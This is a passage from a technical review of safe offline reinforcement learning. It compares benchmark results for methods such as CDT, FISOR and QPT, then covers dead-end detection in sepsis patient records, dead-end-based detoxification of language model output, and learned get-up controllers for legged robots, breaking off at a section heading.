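The user can also request an impossible combination, such as a reward of 90 at a cost of 10. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how CDT prepares for this. CDT finds the recording with the highest reward among those within the cost limit, say one with a reward of 60 and a cost of 8. It then makes a copy in which, at every step, the reward still to come is 30 higher and the cost still to come is 2 higher than in the original. From this copy, the model learns to respond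 to the impossible request by imitating the best safe recording.

A good outcome can also come from luck. Some simulated tasks have random layouts, and Liu and colleagues note that an episode may start with a clear path to the goal. A model given a target of high reward and no cost may then imitate actions that worked only because the path was clear. CDT did perform poorly on the tasks with the most randomness.

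### Expectile regression on costs

CPQ has to detect untried actions and correct their estimates, while expectile regression doesn't use those estimates. To score an action under the best possible recovery, a critic needs the lowest risk available from the next state. A minimum over all actions tends to select an untried action whose risk is underestimated, so the critic needs the minimum over only the actions in the data.

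The method trains two networks, Q(s, a) for the risk of an action and V(s) for the risk of a state. The state network minimises

|τ − 1(Q > V)| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

over the recorded actions, where 1(Q > V) equals 1 if the action's risk is above the state's estimate and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an action that is safer than V gets a weight of 0.9, and an action that is riskier gets 0.1. The safer actions pull harder, so V settles near the lowest recorded risk.

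If the recordings contain three actions from one state, with risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, ordinary regression would set V to their average, 0.5. With τ = 0.9, V is about 0.21, and with τ = 0.99 it is about 0.11. The action network then learns from the target c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × V(s′), where s′ is the recorded next state. The calculation uses only recorded actions.

Using two networks also keeps lucky outcomes from biasing the estimates. Q averages over an action's random results, and V then favours the safer actions. A single network that favoured the best recorded outcomes would rate a risky action as safe because of one lucky escape.

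Zhang and colleagues train the critic of DEA-RRL this way. Because V estimates the risk of a good action at every state, the critic can combine the safe opening of one recording with an escape from another. The theorem behind DEA-RRL assumes the exact risk under the best recovery policy, but expectile regression overestimates this risk whenever τ is below 1 and the recorded actions differ in risk. The estimate also depends on the recordings including good escapes. If every recording near a wall shows a push towards the wall, V is high there, and the critic treats the state as a dead end even if the dot could easily turn away.

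### Finding the largest feasible region

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced FISOR in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. FISOR aims for no violations. It first finds the largest region from which some policy can avoid every violation, then maximises reward inside that region.

To find the region, FISOR uses the idea from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability of scoring a state by the worst moment that follows it. A function h is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere, and

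V_h(s) = min over policies of [max over time steps of h(sₜ)]

Suppose the dot must stay at least 1 unit from a wall, and h is 1 minus the distance. One policy takes the dot to distances of 5, 3, 2 and 4, so h is −4, −2, −1 and −3, and its worst (highest) value is −1. Another policy passes 0.5 units from the wall, so its worst value is 0.5. V_h is the lowest worst value that any policy can achieve. If no policy does better than the first one, V_h is −1 and the state is inside the region. If V_h is positive, the state either already violates the constraint or leads to a violation under every policy.

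DEA-RRL looks for the same boundary by comparing a discounted risk with a threshold that depends on how long a dead end can last. With V_h the boundary is always zero, and the designer doesn't have to know that duration. FISOR learns V_h with the target

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V_h(s′))

and with the same expectile regression, so it too avoids untried actions. The result is exact only as γ approaches 1.

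Zheng and colleagues don't use the expected total cost to find the region because a safe state has a total cost of exactly 0, and a network's estimates always contain some error. A cutoff such as 0.001 therefore excludes many safe states. V_h can be well below zero inside the region, so small errors there do no harm. When they replaced V_h with a cost estimate, the reward fell on all eight tasks in one group, from 0.73 to −0.33 in the worst case. On this scale, 0 is the lowest recorded reward and 1 is the highest.

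The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with weights that depend on the region:

- Inside it, an action counts for more if it leads to more reward, and for nothing if Q_h is positive, because it would lead out of the region.
- Outside it, an action counts for more if it lowers the worst violation still to come, and reward doesn't matter.

FISOR therefore combines the jobs of a task policy and a recovery policy in one network, which learns to switch between them during training. When Zheng and colleagues removed the weights outside the region, the cost on a simulated car task called CarGoal2 rose from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit, and it also rose on the other five tasks they tried. But removing the weights left the policy with no training in those states, so the test shows that a policy needs some training there, but it does not show that learning to recover is better than, for example,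 plain imitation.

FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in small steps. It can represent two good choices, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, where a simpler network might average them and steer into the obstacle. At each time step, FISOR draws 16 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest Q_h.

### The DSRL benchmark

Researchers compare these methods mainly on DSRL, a collection Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It holds more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 simulated tasks. Of these tasks, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, where robots move around hazards or keep to a speed limit, and eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has shorter episodes. The other nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive, where collisions, leaving the road and speeding all count as violations.

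Liu and colleagues produced the recordings by training several safe reinforcement learning algorithms under gradually changing cost limits, merging the resulting episodes and removing near-duplicates. For MetaDrive, they varied how aggressively a standard driver model drove. The recorded behavior therefore ranges from cautious to reckless, but it comes from agents that were trying to do the task, unlike the staged collisions in Recovery RL.

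The main measure is the normalised cost, the policy's average cost per episode divided by the limit, and a value of at most 1 counts as safe. Liu and colleagues tested three limits per task (20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other tasks) and averaged the results. A policy can therefore count as safe even if it exceeds the strictest limit. For example, a policy with a cost of 15 in every setting scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at the lower set of limits, an average of 0.875.

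Each cell below gives the average normalised reward, then the average normalised cost. BCQ-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to an offline algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all recordings | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| Imitating safe recordings only | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
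| BCQ-Lag | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |

Only the simplest method, which imitates just the safe recordings, kept its average cost within the limit in all three groups. It exceeded the limit on six of the 29 tasks outside MetaDrive in Liu and colleagues' full results, although they write that it stayed within the limit on every task. CDT earned more reward but exceeded the limit on 15 of those 29 tasks. CPQ was inconsistent. On MetaDrive it had almost no cost but earned less reward than the worst recorded episode, while on one Safety-Gymnasium task its cost was 12.5 times the limit. The benchmark's makers also developed CDT, but they published the datasets and code so that others could check the results.

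In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 of the 38 tasks with stricter cost limits, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the rest. FISOR stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks, which none of the six other methods did. They used the same settings for every task, which matters because FISOR is meant for users who can't run trials. But they left out the strongest simple method, imitation of the safe recordings. Staying within the limit also falls well short of FISOR's aim of no violations. On CarGoal1, its normalised cost of 0.83 means an average cost of 8.3 per episode.

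### Results from 2026

DSRL is still the standard test, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses it for all its experiments. Hu and colleagues (September 2026) provide the most complete recent comparison, covering all 38 tasks. Their method, QPT, adds a reward critic and a cost critic to CDT's sequence model. During training, these push the predicted action towards higher reward and lower cost, respectively. At run time, the model produces a batch of actions for different requested rewards and costs. QPT discards those whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget and takes the action with the highest estimated reward from the rest.

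| Method | Tasks over the limit, of 38 | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPT | 0 | 0.42, 0.69 | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.71, 0.84 |
| Imitating safe recordings only | 1 | 0.36, 0.74 | 0.58, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.13 |
| FISOR | 5 | 0.31, 2.01 | 0.42, 0.14 | 0.49, 0.20 |
| CPQ | 11 | 0.24, 3.45 | 0.39, 0.29 | −0.05, 0.10 |
| CDT | 15 | 0.51, 2.73 | 0.61, 0.95 | 0.42, 0.57 |
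| COptiDICE | 24 | 0.34, 6.45 | 0.48, 2.12 | 0.07, 0.93 |

All five of FISOR's failures are on tasks that Zheng and colleagues did not include, and on two of those tasks its cost was about 12 times the limit. Imitating the safe recordings earned more reward and had fewer failures than FISOR, except on MetaDrive, where FISOR earned more reward. QPT's advantage over this imitation method is also large only on MetaDrive.

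The size of QPT's lead is uncertain. Hu and colleagues chose the configuration with the highest reward among those that stayed under the cost limit in evaluation, which a user with only recordings could not do. On 13 tasks, QPT's cost was between 90% and 99% of the limit, so with three seeds and 20 episodes per seed, some of those results could exceed it if the tests were repeated. On CarButton2, one of the hardest tasks, QPT stayed under the limit but its reward was −0.33, lower than in any recording.

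The comparison also seems to mix cost limits. Hu and colleagues state that they set the limit to 10 throughout and ran the rival methods themselves. But their scores for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE on the four Button tasks are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, which are averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80. This probably favours the older methods, since their normalised costs would tend to be higher under a limit of 10.

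Other recent results are less clear-cut. *DexDICE* (2026) learns from ten high-performing and ten safe recordings, plus the rest of the dataset without reward or cost labels. It met the limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a re-curated version of DSRL and was the best safe method on 19. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tries to certify that the policy it produces is safe, and reports when it can't. It certified policies on four of the 15 tasks tested. It used limits of 20 and 25, so a method that is "safe on DSRL" in one paper may have met a limit several times looser than in another.

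### How much of the data should be unsafe

Training a safety critic requires data that contains violations. If no recorded transition has a cost, every training target shrinks towards 0, the critic predicts no danger anywhere, and the recovery zone is empty. But violations make a policy that only imitates the data less safe. In Liu and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium results, leaving out the unsafe recordings cut the cost from 3.03 to 0.75 times the limit, but also cut the reward from 0.46 to 0.34.

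Liu and colleagues also altered the datasets to test the effect on the algorithms. In one version, they removed the high-reward episodes from the low-cost half of the range, so that only high-cost episodes had high rewards. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, this generally led to policies with higher reward and higher cost. In another version, they removed the high-reward episodes from the high-cost half, and the policies tended to become safer. Both versions still contained unsafe episodes, so the results depended on whether those episodes were also the most rewarding.

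Wrong labels did more damage to some methods. Liu and colleagues relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward, as might happen if a sensor missed a collision. On Safety-Gymnasium, CPQ's reward dropped sharply and its cost rose. Most algorithms also became safer with more data. BCQ-Lag and CPQ depended heavily on the amount of data, while CDT performed well with small datasets.

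None of these tests varies the unsafe share while keeping the number of transitions fixed. Xu and colleagues used a single mixture, half safe and half unsafe, and Recovery RL's test with 1,000 transitions changed the amount of data, not its composition. The experiments therefore don't show what percentage of unsafe data to aim for. They do indicate that violations help an algorithm that uses correct cost labels to learn where danger starts, and hurt one that copies all the behavior in the dataset.

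### Learning offline only, or practising under guard afterwards

Recovery RL, DEA-RRL and SEVI also start from recorded data, but they use it to prepare a safeguard, and the robot then practises with that safeguard in place. An offline policy stays close to the recorded actions, so its data must include the task done reasonably well. Staged collisions like those in Recovery RL's data would not teach it how to reach the goal.

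Offline methods also use far more data. Assuming full-length episodes, the DSRL datasets contain about 94,000 to 4.4 million transitions, while Recovery RL's largest dataset contained 20,000.

Online training causes violations that offline training avoids, and DEA-RRL still had hundreds of violations on some tasks. But online training also lets the agent find behaviour that is missing from the dataset. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a small dataset could hurt FISOR, and they suggest continuing with online training as a next step.

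*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first trains models of the environment on recordings, because a model trained from scratch is unreliable at the start. The agent then practises with the safety constraint in force. The paper reports that, across 25 runs per experiment, the agent satisfied the constraints in every training episode and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A similar learner without extra caution violated the constraints on some tasks.

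The two approaches' published scores aren't directly comparable because they measure safety differently. In the DEA-RRL tests, a single violation ended the episode, whereas on DSRL a policy can incur a cost of 10 in every episode and still count as safe. A critic's mistake is also likely to do less harm during guarded practice, when people are usually watching, than after an offline policy is deployed.

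## Finding dead ends in existing records: patient data and text

Researchers who train a policy on a fixed dataset such as DSRL can check its estimates by running it in the simulator. Patient records don't allow this check, because doctors can't return a patient to an earlier condition and try another drug. *Medical Dead-ends* (2021), by Fatemi and colleagues, presents a method for such records called dead-end discovery. It learns from the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns when death may have become unavoidable whatever the treatment. The method supplies something like a recovery zone but no recovery policy, because a doctor decides how to respond to the warning.

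### Two value functions

The method trains two critics on the same records, both without discounting. Q_D receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step. Q_R receives +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

If Q_D is exact, its value for giving treatment a in state s satisfies

−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads into a dead end, and F_D is the probability that the patient dies at the next step. M_D is the probability that neither happens but the patient later dies despite the best possible care. Their sum is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of leading into a dead end and a 10% chance of immediate death, and a third of the remaining 30% of patients later die despite the best care. The sum is 0.8, so Q_D is −0.8.

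In a dead end, Q_D is exactly −1 for every treatment. Fatemi and colleagues also prove the converse, that a state is a dead end if Q_D is −1 for every treatment. No state can have a value below −1, so a treatment's value can be −1 only if every possible next state is either death or another state with a value of −1. The same argument applies to each of those states, and so on until the patient dies.

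Q_R is the highest achievable probability of recovery, so it is 0 in a dead end. If every hospital stay ends in death or recovery, the exact values obey Q_R = 1 + Q_D, and the second critic would add no information. But trained networks make errors, so the method raises a flag only if both critics cross their thresholds. Requiring both protects against a training error in one network, but not against a bias in the records, because both networks learn from the same data.

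With discounting, the score would no longer correspond to the probability of death, because a certain death many steps away would score the same as a small risk at the next step. The threshold would also depend on how long a dead end can last, as it does in DEA-RRL. Without discounting, the threshold need not depend on that length, though it may be so close to −1 that small errors matter.

### Ruling treatments out

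Most reinforcement learning research on sepsis looks for the best treatment, which requires estimating what would have happened under every alternative. Ruling out a treatment requires less, namely enough records of similar patients who received it and died. Fatemi and colleagues limit how often a policy π may choose a treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

A policy could choose the treatment in the example at most 20% of the time. This rule satisfies the security condition from Fatemi's 2019 work without first identifying the dead ends, but it doesn't rank the remaining treatments.

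The guarantee also holds despite some errors in Q_D. Q_D must be correct in dead ends, but elsewhere it can be too pessimistic if its estimates stay consistent from one step to the next. Overly optimistic estimates can break the guarantee, and deep Q-learning tends to produce them.

### The sepsis study

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The study included 19,611 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,881 (9.6%) died. Fatemi and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour steps with 44 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure. They defined 25 treatments by combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

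One set of measurements gives little information about how a patient reached their current condition. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, therefore compresses the history of measurements and treatments into 64 numbers. It learns to do this by predicting the next measurements. The two critics use these numbers as the state. Because deaths were rare, every training batch of 64 transitions included two that ended in death.

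The method red-flags a treatment when its Q_D is at most −0.25 and its Q_R is at most 0.75. It red-flags a state when the median Q_D and median Q_R over the 25 treatments meet the same thresholds. The table gives the share of held-out patients with a red flag at various times before the end of their record.

| Hours before the end | State flagged: died | State flagged: survived | Treatment flagged: died | Treatment flagged: survived |
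|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Red flags were rare among survivors, but 78% of the patients who died had no red flag even four hours before the end. At that point, a looser yellow flag, with thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85, identified another 17.6% of those who died, along with 1.5% of survivors. These rates probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers set the thresholds using histograms of the held-out patients.

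The table also counts backwards from the end of the stay, which a doctor at the bedside can't do. Another analysis in the paper starts from each patient's first flag, red or yellow, and includes only patients with at least 24 hours of records before it and 16 hours after. Of these patients, 77 survived and 74 died, so in this group a first flag was about as likely to be followed by survival as by death.

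A red flag is also much weaker evidence than a proof of a dead end. It can mean that the estimated minimum risk of death is only 25%, and because it uses the median, up to 12 of the 25 treatments may still look acceptable. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as exact dead ends, but elsewhere they make the stronger claim that their results confirm that dead ends exist among these patients.

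### Flagging risk earlier

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) presents a method meant to warn sooner than the original. It learns a distribution of possible outcomes for each treatment and scores the treatment by the average of the worst fraction α of those outcomes. A penalty lowers the estimates for treatments that are rare in the data, to limit extrapolation error.

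They tested it on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 died, using one-hour steps. On average, it raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier than the original method. It also flagged survivors earlier, so earlier flags alone don't show better detection. The area under the ROC curve is a better test because it measures how well a score separates the two groups across all thresholds. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

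| Critic | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome only (original method) | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Full distribution of outcomes | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The 20% improvement in detection that the paper claims is the relative increase from 0.66 to 0.79, not 20 more patients in every 100. Adding only the penalty to the original method achieved most of that gain.

The distribution probably adds so little because, without discounting, a stay can only return −1 or 0. If the probability of death is p, the exact worst-case score is then −p/α until it reaches −1. With α = 0.1, a 5% risk scores −0.5 and every risk of 10% or more scores −1, so a score of −1 no longer identifies a dead end. The ranking is the same as with the plain probability, except that all the high-risk patients are treated as equal. Any real improvement must therefore come from how the networks learn.

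Later clinical papers have mostly pursued aims other than finding states beyond help, such as learning which treatments to give. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) learned from records which patient states to penalise. Its sepsis treatment policy never proposed an excessive dose or a sudden change of dose, by the paper's own definitions. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) used 47,144 intensive care stays to learn doses of sedatives and painkillers.

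### What patient records cannot show

If a critic rates a robot's position as a dead end, an engineer can check by putting the robot back there and trying different actions. A patient's record contains only one treatment and one outcome. A flagged patient's death doesn't prove that the flag was right, because another treatment might have worked. Recovery shows that the state wasn't a dead end, but an estimated risk of 25% may still have been accurate.

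Unrecorded causes can also distort the estimates. For example, doctors may give high doses of vasopressors mainly to patients who look sicker in ways the database doesn't record. If half of those patients die, compared with a tenth of those on low doses, the critic will rate the high dose as dangerous, even if more of the sicker group would have died without it. In the sepsis study, doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply around the time the estimated values fell, four to eight hours before the first flag. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatments may have contributed to the decline, but doctors may equally have been responding to it.

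They argue that the patients who died were not inherently different from the survivors, because both groups had similar critic values and organ-failure scores before the first flag. That comparison covers only what the database recorded and the model used. The model's inputs left out illnesses before admission, and its 25 treatments did not include antibiotics. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), a newer benchmark, notes that analyses of sepsis often overlook antibiotics despite their importance.

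A state can also look hopeless because nobody tried the treatment that would have worked. If every recorded patient in some condition received fluids and died, the critic has to estimate the effect of vasopressors alone without any data on it. Killian's penalty makes that estimate more pessimistic, which may improve the warnings but makes this error more likely.

The definition of death in hospital data is another problem, because the record of a patient who died can end when staff disconnect life support or when the patient asks to stop treatment. In one of the paper's example cases, the family requested comfort care and the patient died soon afterwards. If families and doctors tend to stop treating patients in a certain condition, the critic learns that the condition is fatal, even if some of those patients would have survived with continued treatment.

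#### Criticism and replies

The strongest claims in this field concern learned treatment policies. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, reported a higher recovery rate for a learned policy than clinicians achieved. But the records show only what happened under the treatments doctors chose, so the recovery rate of a different policy is an estimate. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, which also proposes new treatment strategies, acknowledges that the field needs to evaluate such strategies better and suggests checking them against established clinical knowledge.

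*medR* (2026) criticises training on survival alone because it can lead to "superstitious learning". A robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent care, so the outcome is a noisy signal of whether each decision was good. *medR* instead rewards improvements in the patient's measurements, and its policy did better than one trained on mortality on the paper's own offline measures. The criticism applies to both of Fatemi's critics, which learn only from the final outcome. However, they would lose their main advantage if they used intermediate rewards, because Q_D would no longer be a probability of death.

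Fatemi and colleagues had partly anticipated these objections. They agree that learned estimates of the best treatment are largely unreliable, and propose the more modest goal of identifying treatments to avoid. They also acknowledge that they did not test the method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review its advice. Killian's study doesn't provide the missing test on another hospital's data, because MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-III and overlaps with it in time. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments, and both groups say that doctors should never deny anyone care based on the flags alone. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* describes the use of such models at the bedside as "still a long way off".

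### Steering text away from toxic endings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*, a 2023 conference paper by Meng Cao and colleagues, treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and a toxic finished text as the bad outcome. Almost any unfinished sentence can still end harmlessly, and people disagree about what counts as toxic, so requiring a toxic ending to be certain would be too strict. The paper instead defines a β-dead-end as a state from which the text will end up toxic with probability at least β.

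A separate, smaller network learns Q_D from recorded text, with a reward of −1 for a toxic ending and no discount. It learns from the token that came next in the recording rather than the best next token, because with such a large vocabulary, extrapolation error would make some untried token look safe in almost every text. The network therefore estimates the risk under typical writing rather than under the best possible continuation, which makes the cap stricter than necessary but still valid in theory.

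At each step the method limits the language model's probability for a token to

(1 + Q_D − ε) / (1 − ε)

and removes the token completely if 1 + Q_D is below the threshold ε. With ε = 0.3, a token with a 60% risk of a toxic ending gets a cap of about 14%, and one with a 75% risk disappears. If the language model gave the first token a probability of only 5%, the cap would change nothing. Most tokens have low probabilities, so removal probably does much of the work.

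The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Perspective API, an automated service, scored the continuations, and people also rated them. For GPT-2 XL, the probability of toxic output fell from 83.2% to 18.5%, a larger reduction than eight other methods achieved. Raising ε reduced toxicity further but made the text less natural. The network doesn't alter the language model and works with any model that shares its vocabulary. Researchers can also check a flagged half-sentence by restarting from it repeatedly and counting the toxic endings, which isn't possible with patient records.

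The toxicity labels remain a weakness. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that earlier detoxification methods damaged models' handling of African American English and text mentioning minority identities more than their handling of other text, and that stronger detoxification widened the gap. This happened because the toxicity data associated the dialect and identity mentions with toxic language. A Q_D network trained on similar labels would probably learn the same association and cap the probability of harmless words.

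Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*, made the approach easier to extend. The original method needs a new Q_D network for every kind of text to avoid. Their version trains one network to predict general features of the finished text and uses a short list of weights for each subject to turn those features into a risk, so adding a subject takes only a simple regression. It beat five other methods at both detoxification and sentiment control, and matched the best one. With a six-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions, it reduced toxic output far more than asking the model to avoid toxicity did.

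*UniDetox* (2025), a later detoxification method, does not use dead-end analysis. It uses GPT-2 XL to produce text with a detoxifying effect, then trains other models on that text. It reduced toxicity in three larger models, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, without retuning for each one.

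## Legged robots: learned fall recovery and getting up

Death ends a patient's record, and in most of the robot experiments so far a violation ended the episode. A walking robot that falls over, however, may be undamaged, and if a controller can stand it up again, the fall only delays it. Legged robots can therefore use a recovery policy after a violation as well as before it.

Without a policy for getting up, a fallen robot needs a person's help. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, robots fell in 26 of 46 trials, and people had to step in after 25 of those falls. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as a reason to train robots to get up by themselves.

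### What a survivable fall costs

Recovery RL's safety critic gives every violation a value of 1 and does not account for what happens afterwards. If the robot can stand up again, a finite penalty for falling makes more sense, just as Kolobov's group used the ticket price as the penalty for missing a concert.

Suppose a robot takes 5 seconds to try to get up, succeeds 97% of the time, and otherwise waits ten minutes for a person. It then loses an average of 5 + 0.03 × 600 = 23 seconds per fall. If a precautionary takeover slows the robot by 5 seconds and always prevents the fall, it saves time on average only when the chance of falling is above 5/23, or about 22%. If one fall in a hundred also breaks a part and stops the robot for a day, the average loss rises to 887 seconds and the break-even chance drops to about 0.6%. The right risk threshold therefore depends heavily on how often falls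 cause damage, but trials of get-up controllers mostly report success rates and times.

A fallen robot can also be in a dead end, for example if its legs are stuck and it can't free them. Only the definition of a dead end from automated planning covers this case, because the violation (the fall) has already happened.

### Learning to get up in simulation

Falls in simulation don't damage hardware, so researchers train get-up policies there and then run them on the real robot without further training. They first need realistic fallen poses. Random joint angles often put a leg inside the body, which makes the simulated physics go wrong. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) instead dropped a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 32 kg, from a height of one metre with a random orientation and random joint angles.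 They let it tumble for 1.2 seconds and started the episode from the resulting state.

He's group used the same technique for the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 metres tall. They collected 20,000 face-up and 20,000 face-down poses and kept half of each for testing. In simulation, their policy got up from 95% of the unfamiliar face-up poses, compared with 65% for a version trained from one standard pose.

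#### Rewards for height and posture

The robot's motion sensor gives the direction of gravity relative to its body. Hwangbo and colleagues penalized the robot by the squared distance between that direction and its direction when the robot is upright, both as unit vectors. The penalty is 0 for an upright robot, 2 for one on its side and 4 for one on its back. For standing up, Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter added a penalty of 1 whenever the body was lower than 35 cm (*Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

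Such rewards guide a humanoid poorly at first, because getting up includes steps that look like setbacks. He et al. note that the torso may have to tilt down for seconds before it can come up.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, sorted their rewards into four groups: reaching the standing pose, the style of the movement, smoothness, and staying upright afterwards. Each group had its own critic. With a single critic for all the rewards, the robot never learned to stand.

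#### Limits on speed and torque

A policy that learns only to stand up tends to move violently. He et al. tested one trained with rewards from computer animation. It got up in 93% of simulated face-up trials, but its commands were almost ten times as jerky as those of their own policy, too rough for a real robot.

If every limit applies from the start, the robot fails to discover how to get up. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore multiplied every cost except the one for orientation by a factor k. They started k at 0.3 and raised it to the power 0.997 after each training iteration, which brings it to about 0.61 after 300 iterations and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot first learns to turn itself over, then learns to do so gently as the costs rise.

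He's group trained two policies. The first learned under weak limits and found a way to stand up in less than a second. The researchers stretched that motion to eight seconds, and the second policy learned to follow it under strict limits, from random poses and on varied ground. A version trained in one stage never learned the task.

Huang's group restricted the policy's actions so that, at each step, it can set each joint's target angle at most β radians from the joint's current angle. A spring-like controller then pulls the joint towards the target, and the pull equals the stiffness times the difference in angle. With the hip stiffness they used in simulation, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 reduces the largest pull from 150 to 37.5 newton-metres.

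#### Help that fades

At first, a simulated upward force of 200 newtons also helped Huang's robot, but only once its trunk was nearly vertical. This force supported almost 60% of the weight of the 35 kg G1. Whenever the robot ended an episode with its head at the target height, β dropped by 0.02 and the force dropped by 20 newtons, until the force reached zero. When trained without the force, the robot learned to rise from a raised platform, but not from the ground, a wall or a slope.

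#### Varied physics

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so researchers vary the simulated physics and train a policy that works across the whole range. Huang's group changed the trunk's mass by −2 to +5 kg, moved the centre of mass by up to 12 cm horizontally, varied friction over a tenfold range, and delayed commands by up to 100 milliseconds. In their tests, varying the centre of mass mattered most.

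Motors are especially hard to simulate. Hwangbo and colleagues collected over a million samples from ANYmal's motors in less than four minutes and used them to train a small network to predict torque. The network's average error on held-out data was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an idealised motor model. Walking policies trained with the idealised model made the real robot fall on its first step.

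A policy can also succeed in simulation but fail on a real robot. He's group trained one policy with a simplified model of the robot's outer shape. It got up in 94% of simulated face-up trials that used the full shape, almost as often as the main policy, but failed all five real-world trials on a flat floor.

### Results on real robots

The table gives the main hardware trials of four learned systems and one hand-designed controller. HumanUP is He's system and HoST is Huang's.

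| Controller | Robot | Start of each trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo's recovery policy | ANYmal | Lying in nine different poses | 9 of 9 succeeded |
| Lee's three behaviours | ANYmal | Lying in 50 poses, then 50 disturbances while standing or walking | 3 failures in over 100 falls |
| HumanUP | G1 | Face up on six surfaces | 78.3% succeeded |
| HumanUP, rolling over only | G1 | Face down on six surfaces | 98.3% succeeded |
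| Unitree's own controller | G1 | Face up on six surfaces | 41.7% succeeded |
| HoST | G1 | On the ground, a platform, a wall or a slope | 20 of 20 succeeded |

#### ANYmal

Hwangbo's nine poses included one almost upside down and two with the robot lying on its own legs. The policy worked on its first attempt on the hardware, and the researchers then raised its success rate to nine out of nine by relaxing the limit on joint speed. Training covered 79 days of simulated time in 11 hours. Developing the policy took about a week, largely because penalties for hard impacts and fast-swinging legs are difficult to write. With only nine trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 28%, at 95% confidence.

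Lee's group provided much stronger evidence by testing over 100 falls. They trained separate policies for turning upright, standing up and walking, because a single policy for all three slipped often and moved too cautiously. A fourth network, the selector, chooses among them 50 times a second. The system failed three times, each time after a joint had turned through a full circle or more, which had hardly ever occurred in training. The group says a simple software change would fix this.

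They also found that the robot's existing height estimator drifts when the robot is lying down, because it relies on the feet touching the ground. As a result, the selector sometimes started the walking policy while the robot was still on the floor, and in one case ANYmal jumped up and hit itself. A small network that estimates height from the joint angles and the direction of gravity solved the problem. The researchers tested only on flat ground and expected the controller to fail on steep or rough terrain.

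*Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) reports similar results on another four-legged robot, Jueying. The learned policy recovered from many kinds of fall, whereas a hand-designed sequence of movements handled only a narrow range. *Learning an Adaptive Fall Recovery Controller for Quadrupeds on Complex Terrains* (2024) notes that recovery on rocks, steep inclines and gaps had still received little attention.

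#### The G1 against its maker's controller

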